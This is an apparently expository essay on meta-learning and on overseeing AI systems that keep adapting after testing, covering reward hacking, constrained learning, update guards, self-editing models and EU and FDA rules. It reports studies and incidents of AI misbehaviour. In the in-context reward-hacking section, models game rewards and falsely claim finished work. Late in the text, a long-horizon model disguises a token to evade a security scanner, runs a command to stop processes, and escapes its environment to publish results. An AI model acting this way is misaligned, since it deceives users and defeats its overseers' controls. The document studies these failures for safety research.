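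Agents sometimes cooperated even when intervals lasted a single step, so that the outer loop optimized no further ahead than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the outer loop exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and is benefiting from that. Two control experiments support their account. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, maximizing total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, so agents can lose myopia without an outer loop too. Q-learning usually repeats its last action, so it mostly compares the −0.5 for repeated defection with the 0 for repeated cooperation.

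The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the agents to a different copy of the environment after every step. If one agent cooperates, another agent receives the benefit, so cooperators no longer outrank defectors. In the small tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, except that agents in small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

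Context swapping did not work well in the team's simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange for a service whose users talk to each other.

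Both outer loops in these experiments acted directly on the agents' weights, which gave them more control than an outer loop that only learns an update rule. The results therefore don't show that a rule like LPG would produce the same effect, but they do show that a discount factor in the inner loop doesn't constrain the whole system. LPG receives the discount factor as an input, but its outer loop determines how the rule uses it.

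### Gaming a reward through feedback in context

In the bandit with the light, the agent fails because it doesn't follow the reward. An agent that follows the reward closely can also fail if the reward is a poor measure of what its designers want. Exploiting this mismatch is called reward hacking or specification gaming. A language model can learn to do this from feedback in its context, without any change to its weights.

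In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models of that year a series of tasks that the models could complete only by gaming them. In one, the model had to convince a user that it had finished work it had not done. After each unsuccessful attempt, the model saw its low reward, reflected on how to improve, and tried again with the earlier attempts still in its context.

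Without feedback, the smallest model, GPT-4o mini, never gamed the reward on this task in 10,000 separate attempts, and GPT-4o did so 0.2 percent of the time. With repeated feedback, GPT-4o mini gamed the reward in 2 percent of 512 runs, while the other models' rates rose from near zero to as much as 97 percent. The more capable models found the strategy more often and after fewer attempts. A test that gave each model a single attempt would have missed almost all of this behavior.

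When learning from context alone, none of the models tested altered the code that computed its reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successes from the easier tasks. When these successes came from runs with feedback, the resulting model altered its reward in two of three training runs, though only in rare cases. It never did so when they came from single attempts. Behavior that starts in a model's context can thus enter its weights if developers train on the results.

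The high rates depend heavily on the setup, because honest work could not earn a high reward in any of these tasks and the model was repeatedly prompted to do better. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that gaming would probably make up only a small fraction of successful attempts in realistic training. They also note that the models were not always coherently deceptive, and sometimes tried to complete the remaining work after being told it was too late. The experiment shows that learning in context can lead a model to a strategy it would almost never try at first, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It also isn't evidence of a hidden mesa-objective, since the models were pursuing the reward shown in the prompt.

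Later work supports the general mechanism. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models numerical rewards for their earlier responses. New responses kept improving as the record of responses and rewards grew, even when the same model had assigned the rewards. A model that can improve a score in this way can also exploit errors in it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes reward hacking during use from reward hacking during training.

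*COBALT* (2026) is the closest to a newer test, though it isn't a replication. It gave models coding tasks in which some of the test cases used as feedback were wrong. The models could change only their programs, not the tests, so a model with a correct program should have left it alone. Even the latest models the paper examined often changed their programs in response to incorrect feedback. Adding examples with faulty feedback to the training data reduced this behavior, but a considerable amount remained. This partial success is consistent with the bandit calculation, in which a learner that has received only correct signals has no reason to doubt them, but even occasional errors in training can teach it to doubt.

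## Limits on what a learned rule can do

More varied training makes many of these failures less likely but rules none of them out. To get a guarantee, developers have to restrict the system another way. They can build the network so that certain biases are impossible, require the agent to keep a specified quantity below a limit, or check each update before the agent adopts it.

### Networks that ignore labels

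Suppose arm 1 pays off 75 percent of the time and arm 2 pays off 25 percent of the time in every training task. Like the agent that always pulled the lit arm, an RL² agent trained on these tasks will ignore the rewards and pull arm 1, even in a new task where the payoff rates are swapped.

*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag et al., 2021) uses a similar bandit to explain why memory-based learners tend to generalize worse than update rules such as LPG. In an ordinary recurrent network, each arm has its own weights, so the outer loop can build in a preference for arm 1. LPG applies the same rule to every action, so the outer loop cannot build in such a preference.

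The symmetric learning agent (SymLA) is a memory-based learner made of many copies of one small recurrent network, one for each input-action pair. The copies share the same weights, exchange messages and all receive the reward, but each has its own hidden state. The outer loop can change only the shared weights, so the agent can learn to distinguish one bandit arm from another only through experience within the task.

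For a bandit, let h be the history of pulls and rewards, and let ρ be a relabeling of the arms. The architecture enforces

$$\pi(\rho(a) \mid \rho(h)) = \pi(a \mid h)$$

If the agent pulls arm 1 with probability 0.8 after a reward from arm 1, it must pull arm 2 with probability 0.8 after a reward from arm 2. Before the first pull, the history is empty, so swapping the arms doesn't change it and the agent must choose each arm with probability one half. In the training tasks above, the symmetric agent's expected reward from its first pull is 0.5, while the biased agent's is 0.75. But the symmetric agent can find the better arm in either version of the task. The equation holds only on average over the random starting values of the hidden states.

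Kirsch and colleagues compared SymLA with an ordinary recurrent agent on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The two performed comparably when inputs and actions had the same order as in training. When the team shuffled the order, SymLA did as well as before and the ordinary agent failed.

In another test, a grid contained a heart worth 1 point and a trap worth −1. The ordinary agent learned to go straight for hearts and kept doing so after the team swapped the two rewards. SymLA started near zero in both versions and learned from experience which object to collect. An agent built this way also could not have a fixed habit of following the light in the earlier bandit, if each arm's light had its own input. This guarantee depends on having separate inputs. Hearts and traps had separate channels, so swapping their rewards amounted to relabeling two inputs.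 In an ordinary camera image, both objects would appear in the same pixels, and relabeling the pixels would not turn a heart into a trap.

Symmetry doesn't ensure that the agent learns well. SymLA can handle a different number of arms from the one it trained on. Kirsch and colleagues measured how much less reward it earned over 100 pulls than it would have by always pulling the best arm. On 12 arms, the shortfall was 17 whether the rule had trained on 8 arms or 12. But on two arms, it was 20 for a rule trained on 12 arms, compared with 4.2 for one trained on two. The equation also permits a rule that makes the agent favor the arm with the lowest reward, since such a rule treats all labels alike.

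### Bounds on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step, separate from the reward. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) extended this to a series of tasks and proved what they describe as the first guarantees for that setting. Within each task, their agent uses a hand-written algorithm that increases the reward while the constraints hold and otherwise reduces a cost that is over its limit. The outer loop learns the starting policy and the learning rate. When the tasks are similar, the starting policy can be close to the best policy for each of them, which tightens the bound on constraint violations.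 More learning steps also tighten the bound, and in the simplest version of the result, four times as many steps halve it.

The quantity they bound is an average over T tasks:

$$\bar{R}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_{c,t}(\hat\pi_t)\big] - d_t\Big)$$

Suppose the limit is 10 in each of ten tasks. If the cost is 5 in nine tasks and 50 in the tenth, the average is 9.5, which is below the limit despite the violation in the tenth task. The same can happen within a task, because a policy with a cost of zero in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth has an expected cost of exactly 10. The average also excludes costs during learning, since π̂ is the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. It can therefore be low even if a particular step causes serious harm. Khattar and colleagues leave zero constraint violation to future work.

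Newer methods close some of these gaps. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains a frozen-weight learner with a method called SCARED, which requires the expected cost of every episode to stay within the budget. Training penalizes only the excess in episodes that go over. If three episodes have expected costs of 16, 8 and 5 and the budget is 10, the penalty is proportional to 6, and the unused budget in the other two episodes doesn't reduce it. The agent also receives the budget as an input and behaves more cautiously when it is smaller.

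The paper proves that if its idealized training procedure converges, the result is the best policy that stays within the budget. Because the proof concerns the training objective, it doesn't guarantee that a real network has reached that policy, or that the network will stay within the budget on tasks unlike those it trained on. For such tasks, the evidence is experimental.

The algorithm in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses in a new task, including while it is learning, meets the limit on expected cost. In simulation, the algorithm collects a set of training tasks, a near-optimal policy for each, and one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the new task, the agent starts with the cautious policy, gradually mixes in the most promising of the others,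 and discards that candidate if the measured rewards or costs differ too much from those predicted in simulation.

They express the constraint as a safety value that must not be negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, this value lies between −10 and 10. Suppose the cautious policy has a value of 2. Leaving out small error terms, their formula first gives the candidate a weight of 2/(2 + 20), or 1/11. Even if the candidate had the worst possible value, −10, the mixture's value would be (10 × 2 − 10)/11, or about 0.9, which is still safe. But the agent carries out a mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each episode and following it to the end, so it would follow the untested candidate in about one episode in 11. The guarantee covers the average over that draw, so a single episode can still go badly.

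The theorem's conditions are demanding. A single policy must be safe in every possible task by some margin, and the new task must come from the training distribution. In the example, if that margin is 2, nearly every new task must also closely match a training task, with rewards, costs and transition probabilities that differ by no more than about 0.0013. Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment used a seven-by-seven grid.

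*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) aims for constraints that hold at every state the agent visits. It evaluates safety in an "information space", which combines the agent's situation with what it knows about the task. For example, a robot that doesn't yet know whether the floor is slippery may have to treat a position near a staircase as unsafe, even if that position would be safe on a dry floor. This requirement is appropriate when a single violation is unacceptable, but a safety estimate that comes from training can be wrong.

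The proofs by Khattar et al. and by Ni and Kamgarpour depend on a hand-written procedure for learning within each task. The outer loop supplies only a starting point or a set of candidate policies. Neither proof applies to RL² or DiscoRL, where a neural network replaces that procedure.

### Checking each update

Developers can also leave the learned rule unchanged and check its updates before applying them. For example, if the loss is f(x) = x² and x is currently 2, the loss is 4. Suppose the learned rule would move x to 3, where the loss is 9. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would move x to 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, where the loss is 2.56. A guard that compares the two resulting losses would use the gradient step instead.

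*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) uses this comparison. Each accepted step reduces the loss at least as much as the gradient step would have. In the example, a gradient step multiplies the loss by 0.64, so after 20 guarded steps the loss is at most 4 × 0.64²⁰, or about 0.0005, whatever the learned rule proposes. The general proof requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. For losses with several valleys, the paper claims convergence only to a local minimum.

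The guard is strict enough to refuse a move from 2 to 1.7, which lowers the loss to 2.89, because the gradient step lowers it further. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier, more lenient safeguard. It measures how far the fallback algorithm would move from the proposed point, which indicates how far that point is from a solution. In the example, this distance is 0.2 times the absolute value of x. The safeguard accepts a proposal if the distance is at least slightly smaller than a reference value based on earlier steps.

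If the reference is the larger of the last two accepted distances, and those were 1.6 and 1, the safeguard would accept a move from 1 back up to 1.5. Heaton and colleagues allow this because a learned algorithm can reach a better final result by getting worse for a few steps. They still prove convergence for convex problems, which have no false minima. In one test on unfamiliar data, their safeguard rejected the learned step only at iterations 2, 7 and 12.

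Vítků and colleagues tested their guard on an optimizer that had learned to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits. On that task, the unguarded optimizer was faster than gradient descent at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version kept improving. On a different type of network, the unguarded optimizer diverged almost immediately, while the guarded version closely followed gradient descent.

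Noise was a problem in these experiments even though they used ordinary supervised learning, where the loss is easy to measure. The team let the learned optimizer and gradient descent each take ten steps, then compared their average losses on ten fresh batches of data. Without this averaging, the guard switched erratically between the two. In one experiment, the guarded version still started to diverge after 20,000 steps, when the difference between the two options had apparently become smaller than the measurement error. Using more steps and batches solved the problem.

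Reinforcement learning requires comparing returns, which are much harder to measure. Suppose the current policy succeeds in 50 percent of episodes and the proposed one in 52 percent. With 100 episodes for each, the typical error in the measured difference is about 7 percentage points, and the worse policy looks better in roughly four out of ten comparisons. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 5,000 episodes per policy for a single update, and an agent makes many updates in its lifetime.

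Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm must handle the same noise. In the example with a safety value of 2, if 100,000 episodes are planned and the confidence parameter δ is 0.001, the agent would, according to their formulas, use only the cautious policy for about 16,000 episodes before the first change.

Testing a policy by running it also means that any harm happens before the test can reject the policy. A developer could instead try to estimate the new policy's return from old experience. But Khattar and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for this can have high variance when the old and new policies differ a lot, which is when a check matters most.

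Checking how much each update changes the policy would avoid these problems. The agent's action probabilities are known exactly for any state, so the check could compare them before and after a proposed update and take a smaller step if they changed too much. Unlike DiscoRL's penalty on extreme targets, this check would still apply after discovery. It would limit how fast the policy changes in the states it checks, but it would not ensure that the change is an improvement.

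### Recovery through continued training

An agent that has stopped learning on an unfamiliar task might recover if its developers resume updating its weights. Researchers call a learning algorithm "consistent" if, given unlimited data, it finds the best solution to any task. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tests how much this property matters when data is limited. It compares MAML, which updates its weights by design, with two memory-based learners, RL² and VariBAD. VariBAD trains a separate network to infer the task and passes the result to the policy.

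The team trained each agent on one group of tasks and tested it on another. For example, agents that had learned to reach goals on the left side of a circle had to reach goals on the right. The table shows average scores on unfamiliar tasks. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch on that task, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained one.

| Agent | Navigation | Navigation, sparse rewards | Cheetah, new speed | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
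|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With frozen weights, the memory-based learners mostly failed, and on ordinary navigation they did worse than untrained agents. Updating their weights helped in every case. The comparison is unequal, because the frozen agents adapted within a few episodes, while the retrained agents had 2 to 10 million steps of experience. The scores also use each agent's best performance during retraining, so they don't show whether that performance lasted.

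MAML's score of 0 shows a case where the theoretical property doesn't help. In this version of the navigation task, the agent received no reward unless it came close to the goal. MAML searched only where it had found goals in training, so it never received a reward, and every gradient was exactly zero. VariBAD did somewhat better, apparently because updates to its other components also changed the policy's behavior, so the agent started to wander and sometimes found the goal.

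Xiong and colleagues found that continued updating slightly reduced performance on familiar tasks. Developers would therefore like to turn it on only for unfamiliar tasks, which requires a way to detect them. The team also expects that consistency may be harder to restore for learned loss functions. This seems plausible, because more updates won't help if the rule itself produces bad ones on unfamiliar experience. The updates that helped RL² and VariBAD were ordinary gradient steps, so a guard with a hand-written fallback might work better for a learned update rule.

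### Limits on a memory-based learner

A guard needs a proposed update, a way to test it and a safe alternative. A memory-based learner with frozen weights provides none of these in a useful form. The network computes its next action and its new memory in the same pass. With a transformer, a developer could discard the latest entry in the context, but that would withhold an observation the agent might need to behave safely.

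The remaining options are to limit the agent's actions, inputs or memory. A limit on actions can be very strong. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the remaining budget as the original budget minus the costs so far in the episode. Suppose a filter is given the highest possible cost of every action and blocks any that could exceed the remaining budget. If a zero-cost action is always available, the total cost can never exceed the budget in any episode, whatever the agent has learned. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on expected cost, but outside simple environments people seldom know the cost of every action in advance.

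Limits on a learned rule's inputs are easy to enforce but imprecise. For example, RL² performed at chance on bandit tasks when its input did not include rewards, so withholding rewards prevents most useful learning as well as harmful learning.

To limit an agent's memory precisely, a developer must know what the memory represents. In the linked bandit, an ideal agent only needs to remember *d*, the evidence for arm 1 minus the evidence for arm 2. Once *d* reaches 50, the agent favors arm 2 only after 51 failures in a row on arm 1. If a developer caps *d* at 3, four failures are enough. The cap keeps the agent responsive if the arms change, but also makes it more likely to abandon a good arm after bad luck. In a trained RL² network, no single number is labeled *d*, so the developer would first have to find where the network stores it. Clearing the whole memory or shortening the context doesn't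 require this knowledge, but it also removes useful information.

### A constrained agent with the wrong goal

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on how little dirt its camera detects, and the robot learns to point the camera at a blank wall. If its network is symmetric, it would learn the same behavior after someone relabeled its sensors and motors. A limit on collisions wouldn't prevent the behavior, because a robot that faces a wall doesn't bump into anything. A guard that compares returns would accept the updates that led to it, since each one raised the measured return, and the learning would converge.

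All three guarantees could hold for this robot because they concern invariance, cost and convergence, not what its designers wanted. They also wouldn't reveal a mesa-objective that the agent pursued without breaking the limits. The cost bound comes closest to helping, because the designers could add a cost for turning the camera away from the floor. That would discourage this trick, but the designers would have to think of it first, and the robot could still look for another way to make the dirt disappear from view.

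## Overseeing systems that keep learning after testing

With limits of this kind, developers still have to rely heavily on testing, which they usually do before release. If the system keeps learning, the results describe it only as it was when tested, because later experience can change its behavior even if nobody changes its weights.

### Frozen weights and changing behavior

The weights of a memory-based learner determine how it responds to each possible history, so two copies with the same weights can act differently if their histories differ. For example, suppose one copy of an RL² agent in a bandit task has just seen arm 1 give a reward eight times in a row, and another has seen it fail eight times. The first copy pulls arm 1 and the second pulls arm 2, but a tester who compared their weights would find no difference. A test that starts with an empty memory checks only how the agent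 responds to an empty history.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a bandit with two arms and two possible rewards, each step has four possible outcomes, so 20 steps allow 4²⁰ histories, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take about 35 years.

Now suppose that inspection has shown that the agent's memory holds only four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm. After 20 steps these numbers add up to 20, which leaves

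$$\binom{23}{3} = 1{,}771$$

distinct end states. A tester could put the memory into each of them and check the agent's next action in under two seconds. Covering every earlier step as well takes 10,626 states. If the arms are linked and the memory holds only *d*, the sufficient statistic for that task, just 21 end states remain.

Testers can rely on this smaller set of tests only if they have described the agent's memory correctly. About 11.7 billion different histories lead to five successes and five failures on each arm. If the memory holds only these counts, testing any one of these histories is enough. If it also records the order of events, the agent could act normally after almost all of them and differently after a few, and a single test would almost certainly miss this. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that their networks stored such extra information. A careful tester would therefore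 run many histories with the same counts and check that they lead to the same action.

A tester who can't explain how the agent's memory works can still test the agent on randomly chosen histories. If 3,000 of them produce no bad action, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such histories would. But this holds only for histories drawn in the same way, and real users may produce very different ones.

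### Where adaptation accumulates

A system built on a language model can store what it learns in its context, in notes it keeps between sessions, or in its weights, and an overseer has different options for each.

| | Log | Reset | Compare with a snapshot | Test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context or hidden state | All inputs and actions; for a recurrent network, also the hidden state | Start a new session | Ask the same question with an empty and a full context | At several points in a long session |
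| Stored notes | Each note and the episode that led to it | Delete notes or restore an older set | Ask the same questions with the old and the new notes | After every new note or batch of notes |
| Weights | Training data, settings and a copy of the weights at each update | Restore an earlier copy | Ask both versions the same questions | The full set of tests after each update |

The tests should run on a copy of the agent, because an agent that keeps learning can also learn from the tests. Resets have to cover every place where the agent may have stored what it learned. For example, if an agent writes a note based on a bad experience and its developers later train it on the results, deleting the note doesn't remove its effect on the weights.

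### A language model that writes its own training data

In 2025, a team at MIT trained language models to decide how to update their own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call the method SEAL. To absorb a passage of text, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from it.
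2. Ordinary finetuning on the self-edit changes the model's weights.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers.

SEAL's learning rule is partly learned and partly hand-written. The outer loop learns what the model trains on, but not how a piece of text turns into a weight change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program by which a system modifies itself, but SEAL restricts it to training data and settings and leaves the update operator fixed.

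The team tested SEAL on a model with 7 billion parameters. Before finetuning, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly without the passage in view. Finetuning on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5 percent, while finetuning on self-edits the model wrote before any outer-loop training raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0 percent, slightly more than with study material from the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3 percent).

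In a second experiment, a smaller model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edits specified how to transform the examples into more training data, along with settings such as the learning rate. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20 to 72.5 percent (29 of 40 attempts). The test used eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with a good choice of settings.

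An overseer can read every self-edit but can't tell from the text what else the update will change, even if the text contains only true statements about the latest passage. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update, its performance on them gradually declined.

Their retest is a good template for oversight, although it covered only knowledge of the passages. A developer would also want to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If each update teaches one passage, retesting every passage learned so far after each update takes about 500,000 tests for 1,000 passages.

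SEAL also complicates oversight because the same model writes the self-edits and learns from them. If its updates accumulate, the way it writes self-edits can change too. DiscoRL's meta-network, by contrast, keeps its weights fixed while the agent changes. Zweiger and colleagues mention a version of SEAL in which a separate teacher model writes the self-edits for a student. If developers froze the teacher, they could test the student with a fixed source of updates.

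### Safety decline in self-evolving agents

The most direct evidence on how continued adaptation affects safety comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that improve themselves through use, and called it "misevolution" when this caused unintended harm.

In one experiment, an agent's notes changed while its model's weights stayed the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters, worked through a set of software problems three times and summarized the strategies that had helped. Without these strategies in its context, it refused 99.4 percent of requests to write harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6 percent. With them, it refused 54.4 percent and produced working harmful code for 20.6 percent.

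This experiment doesn't show why the strategies weakened the refusals. Any long text about solving coding problems might have a similar effect, and a control with neutral notes of the same length would help to settle this. The size of the drop matters more than its cause to someone who approved the agent based on the 99.4 percent figure.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records of past interactions favored a bad shortcut. In one, a medical agent that had received good feedback for being reassuring told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took such shortcuts in more than 60 percent of cases, and no model did so without the records. The team designed the records to be misleading, so this rate shows how easily memory can mislead a model but not how often it does in ordinary use.

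How safety declined over time depended on whether the adaptation accumulated in the model's weights or in the agent's memory. To study changes in weights, the team used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and trains on solving them. They ran it for 200 steps, testing the model's safety every ten, and safety fell gradually. To study memory, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

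This is thin evidence for a general difference between weights and memory, because it comes from one simulated scenario with ten questions per check. The mechanism is plausible, though, since one note can affect every later decision, while a single small training step usually changes little. For the same reason, a run of good results is weak evidence that an agent with a memory is safe. In this scenario, the sixth check found a problem after five clean ones.

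The size of a modification isn't a reliable guide either. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined how to tell when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model under EU law. One approach it describes compares the two versions' capabilities or individual answers, and the other uses indirect measures of the modification process. One line about refunds would look negligible on most indirect measures. Comparing individual answers is also more informative than comparing average scores, because two versions that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly could still differ on as many as 40.

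The team used logs to explain the collapse afterward, but logs can't be relied on to reveal a problem in advance. In the Absolute-Zero experiments, safety fell even though the model's self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so someone reviewing that data for dangerous content would have approved it.

The program around a model can change as well. AFlow, a method that searches for better ways to organize an agent's work, arrived at a harmless-looking procedure that produces three solutions and selects one. When a request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the more detailed and therefore more dangerous solution, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. In another case, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.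 It hadn't changed, so a check that runs only when something is modified would have missed the problem.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original level. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. Deleting the notes would restore SE-Agent's original refusal rate, since its weights never changed, but would also remove the strategies that improved its programming.

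### Failures that appear only in long runs

Short tests can miss important behavior even when an agent keeps no notes and its weights don't change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

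In one case, a security scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, openly stating that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The blocked attempt was in the model's context and shaped the next one, so a test that ended at the first block would have recorded that the scanner had worked.

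OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures it had observed. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the model to retain them. A new monitor reviews the session as a whole instead of single actions, and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

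OpenAI gives no figures for this, and it acknowledges that a replay doesn't always lead the model to the same actions. In one case rated "low severity", the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. The rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the model attempted. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between the model's return and the post, but that is a short time to judge a system whose earlier failures were unexpected.

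The general approach still makes sense for any learner that adapts in context. Testers have to make test runs as long as runs in actual use, include obstacles and rejections, and judge the whole sequence of actions.

### Changing oneself and training a successor

These systems all adapt, but only some of them have a learned learning rule.

| System | What changes during use | Where its way of learning comes from |
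|---|---|---|
| RL², LaMer | Hidden state or context | An outer loop trained it |
| Disco103 | The agent's weights and the rule's own memory | An outer loop trained the meta-network |
| SEAL | The model's weights | An outer loop trained the choice of data and settings; people wrote the finetuning step |
| Absolute-Zero | The model's weights | People wrote the training procedure; the model proposes the tasks |
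| SE-Agent | Stored strategies | People wrote the procedure for summarizing; the model's ability to use the summaries is a by-product of its training |
| AFlow | The program around the model | People wrote the search procedure |

The declines Shao and colleagues measured therefore occurred in systems whose update procedures people had written and could read. They show that even a readable procedure can have results nobody expected, but they aren't evidence that learned rules are especially dangerous.

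A system that changes itself also differs from one that devises training methods for another model. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI's long-running model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate. The schedule led to a significant improvement, but the model that devised it didn't change. Writing CG-FPD didn't change GPT-5.2 either.

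Such methods are often readable code or formulas, and the new model is a separate object that overseers can test before anyone uses it. An agent that adapts during use has no natural point at which to stop and test it. But a training method can spread to many models, and its inventor can't take it back. OpenAI's model had instructions to report its results only on an internal channel, but it got out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but resetting the model would not have stopped the schedule from spreading, because other participants had already seen it. Several later records built on it.

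### Rules for systems that continue to learn

European and American regulators both have rules for products that change after approval. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" in its definition of an AI system (quoted from Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition doesn't mention weights, so it seems to cover an agent that adapts only through its memory. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products.

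Providers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. A recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles, adds that the changes must also have been assessed during the first assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

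According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for*, Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The refund agent shows how such a feedback loop can form. A refund brought a high rating, and the rating led to more refunds. The same newsletter describes a fallback that has never been tested as only an assumption, which is also true of a developer's untested plan to restore an earlier version of an agent.

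These requirements don't apply yet because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The new dates don't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43. But a conformity assessment by definition checks a system against requirements such as those in Article 15, so Article 43(4) can have little practical effect until they apply.

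Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. It is unclear whether learning alone could count as such a change. If it doesn't, an agent released in November 2027 could keep adapting for years without an assessment. The Omnibus also added "AI systems that learn from their environment" as a separate category to the list that assessment bodies must use to specify which systems they want to assess. An authority can therefore ask whether a body is competent to assess this type of system in particular.

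In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, their expected impact, and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make these modifications without a new submission for each one.

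This permission is narrow, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The plan must list the change, and the manufacturer must carry it out exactly as the plan specifies. Otherwise, the ordinary rules for modified devices apply. The engineering firm StarFish Medical notes that the guidance covers automatic updates. Healthcare Dive reports that planned changes should be specific and testable, and that manufacturers should specify whether updates will be automatic and whether they will differ between sites. Differences between sites matter for a device that learns from its own patients, because two hospitals could be using different versions after a year. FDA guidance is generally not binding, but a manufacturer that wants to skip later submissions needs the agency to accept its plan.

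### Predetermining a change that nobody understands

Both systems allow a change if someone has described and assessed it in advance. What this requires of a learned rule is unclear. Even for a simple hand-written rule, a provider can't state the exact result of future learning, because the result depends on data that doesn't exist yet. If the law required providers to state the exact result, no system that continues to learn could qualify.

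A provider could instead specify the procedure. An assessor could use DPO's formula to work out in general what changes to expect. For Disco103, the provider could submit the meta-network's weights and the current state of its memory. These specify the procedure just as exactly, but they don't describe in general what changes to expect. Submitting them would arguably satisfy the word "predetermined", but not the purpose of having someone assess the changes.

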